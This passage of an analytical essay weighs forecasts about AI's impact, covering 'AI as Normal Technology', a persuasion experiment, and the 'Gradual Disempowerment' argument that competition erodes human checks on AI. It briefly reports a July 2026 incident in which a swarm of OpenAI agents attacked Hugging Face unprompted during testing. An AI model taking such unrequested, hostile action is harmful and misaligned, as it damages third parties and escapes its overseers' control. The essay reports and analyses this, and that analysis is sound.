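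They also made two unusually clear predictions about capability. They expect AI not to do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The best models still trailed superforecasters in October 2025, but the Forecasting Research Institute projected from the trend that they would catch up around the end of 2026. In an experiment published in May 2025, people took a quiz for money while a partner tried to sway their answers. A language model was better than paid human partners at talking them into wrong answers that lost them money. This is some evidence against the persuasion prediction, but the human partners were not trained persuaders and the sums were small, so the prediction still holds so far, though only if it is read narrowly.

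Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge because companies will find poorly controlled AI too unreliable to be worth using. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. The attack shows that a leading company could fail to contain its agents even though it had commercial reasons to avoid the embarrassment. Because it happened during testing, it isn't evidence that companies will sell uncontrolled systems to customers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue more convincingly against handing AI to a few trusted companies or governments, which they say would create the concentration of power that people should fear.

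In November 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, published an article with several of the *AI 2027* writers listing what they agreed on. Both sides accepted that AI would be a normal technology until someone built "strong AGI", roughly a system that could do nearly everything people can, and that strong AGI arriving soon would not be normal. This makes the thesis of *AI as Normal Technology* clearer but narrower, because someone who expects strong AGI in 2028 can now accept most of it as a description of the years before. A good early test is whether AI spreads through medicine, law and government about as slowly as earlier software did. If AI transforms several of these or similarly regulated fields within five years, the paper's comparison of AI with electricity will have failed.

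### Losing influence without a takeover

Jan Kulveit and five colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of society without any AI rebelling. They say that governments, companies and cultures mostly serve people, partly because they need people. A state needs taxpayers and soldiers, a company needs workers and customers, and artists need an audience. If AI fills these roles better and more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to do what people want. Kulveit and his colleagues fear this could end in an "effectively irreversible loss of human influence".

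Competition drives the process. Suppose a company sells a product for $100 and spends $97 making it, including $5 for people to check its AI systems' decisions. A rival that drops the checks spends $92 and can sell at $95. If the first company matches that price, it loses $2 on every sale, even if its owners and customers would all prefer to keep the human checks. A law requiring the checks solves the problem among companies within one country, but not for those that compete with foreign companies.

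This is an argument from incentives, like Bakunin's, and there is some evidence for it. In the Moscow coup of August 1991, an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. A commander with an automated army would not need soldiers' consent. Kulveit and his colleagues also cite states that live on oil revenue, which can ignore their citizens more easily because they don't need to tax them. The political scientist Michael Ross found that oil makes democracy less likely. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and found no such effect. Norway was a stable democracy before it discovered oil in 1969 and has remained one.

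Norway's experience suggests that Kulveit and his colleagues underrate one way people could adapt. People can use their influence while they still have it to set up institutions that do not depend on their labour. Pensioners do little paid work, for example, but politicians in most democracies are careful not to offend them, because they vote. The researchers would reply that pensioners live in a society whose workers expect to retire too, and that a vote is worth little if officials no longer need anyone's cooperation to carry out a decision. They also expect a loss of influence in one area to spread to others, as when rich companies pay for political campaigns. The main point in dispute is how far the vote could protect people if the whole population lived as pensioners do, and no country has been in that position.

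Their argument has no date or central number, so it is harder to refute than Amodei's, but they do propose things to measure, such as how much of the economy depends on AI instead of human labour. The share of American business income that goes to workers is a poor test. It fell from about 63% in 2000 to about 56% in recent years, as their argument would predict, but most of the fall came before 2012, when AI had almost no effect. A better test would be to count how many loans, dismissals, benefit claims and military targets are decided by a machine, with no one who has the time and authority to overrule it. Rapid growth in that number would support the argument if courts and voters were also losing the power to reverse the decisions, while it would weaken the argument if companies kept paying for human checks that no law requires.

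### Machines that do research and make decisions

One could accept every criticism of the old forecasts and still argue that they are irrelevant to AI, because no earlier technology did research or made decisions. A tractor replaced farm workers, but it could not design a better tractor or choose what to plant. Machines improved only as fast as people improved them, so people had time to respond. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and METR's estimate for Anthropic is consistent with this.

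This is a good reason to distrust base rates that come from tractors and power stations. In 1939, nobody could have predicted the atomic bomb from the past improvement of explosives. But a physicist could calculate, from the measured masses of uranium and the lighter atoms it splits into, that fissioning uranium releases about twenty million times as much energy as exploding the same weight of TNT. Nobody has a comparable measurement for calculating what a million artificial researchers would discover, so forecasters still have to guess.

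Past predictions mostly show how people forecast. The Air Staff would have been wrong to extrapolate from 21 tons of bombs, however much damage bombs could do. Amodei's estimate of a tenfold rate of discovery and Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate of "decades" also rest on a few cases, so they need the same scrutiny. If AI is unlike anything before it, the case for optimism is also weaker, because Amodei can't then take much comfort from humanity's move from farming to industry.

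How much automated research speeds up a field depends on what else slows the field down. If a project spends half its time on thinking and half on waiting for experiments, infinitely fast thinking would only double its speed. If waiting takes a tenth of the time, the speedup is at most tenfold. Amodei accepts this limit, writing that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", but he expects AI to find ways to shorten the wait. Readers can check how much time each field spends waiting, and the share may be very different in mathematics and in research on ageing.

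The closest precedents for machines that make decisions are people who decided on behalf of others. In most of the many cases on record, from Cabet's colony to Soviet planning, the outcome depended on whether anyone could correct or dismiss the people in charge. Soviet officials also needed clerks and soldiers to carry out their orders. Software that can do the work of both gives people fewer chances to refuse, even though an AI system may have no ambitions like an official's.
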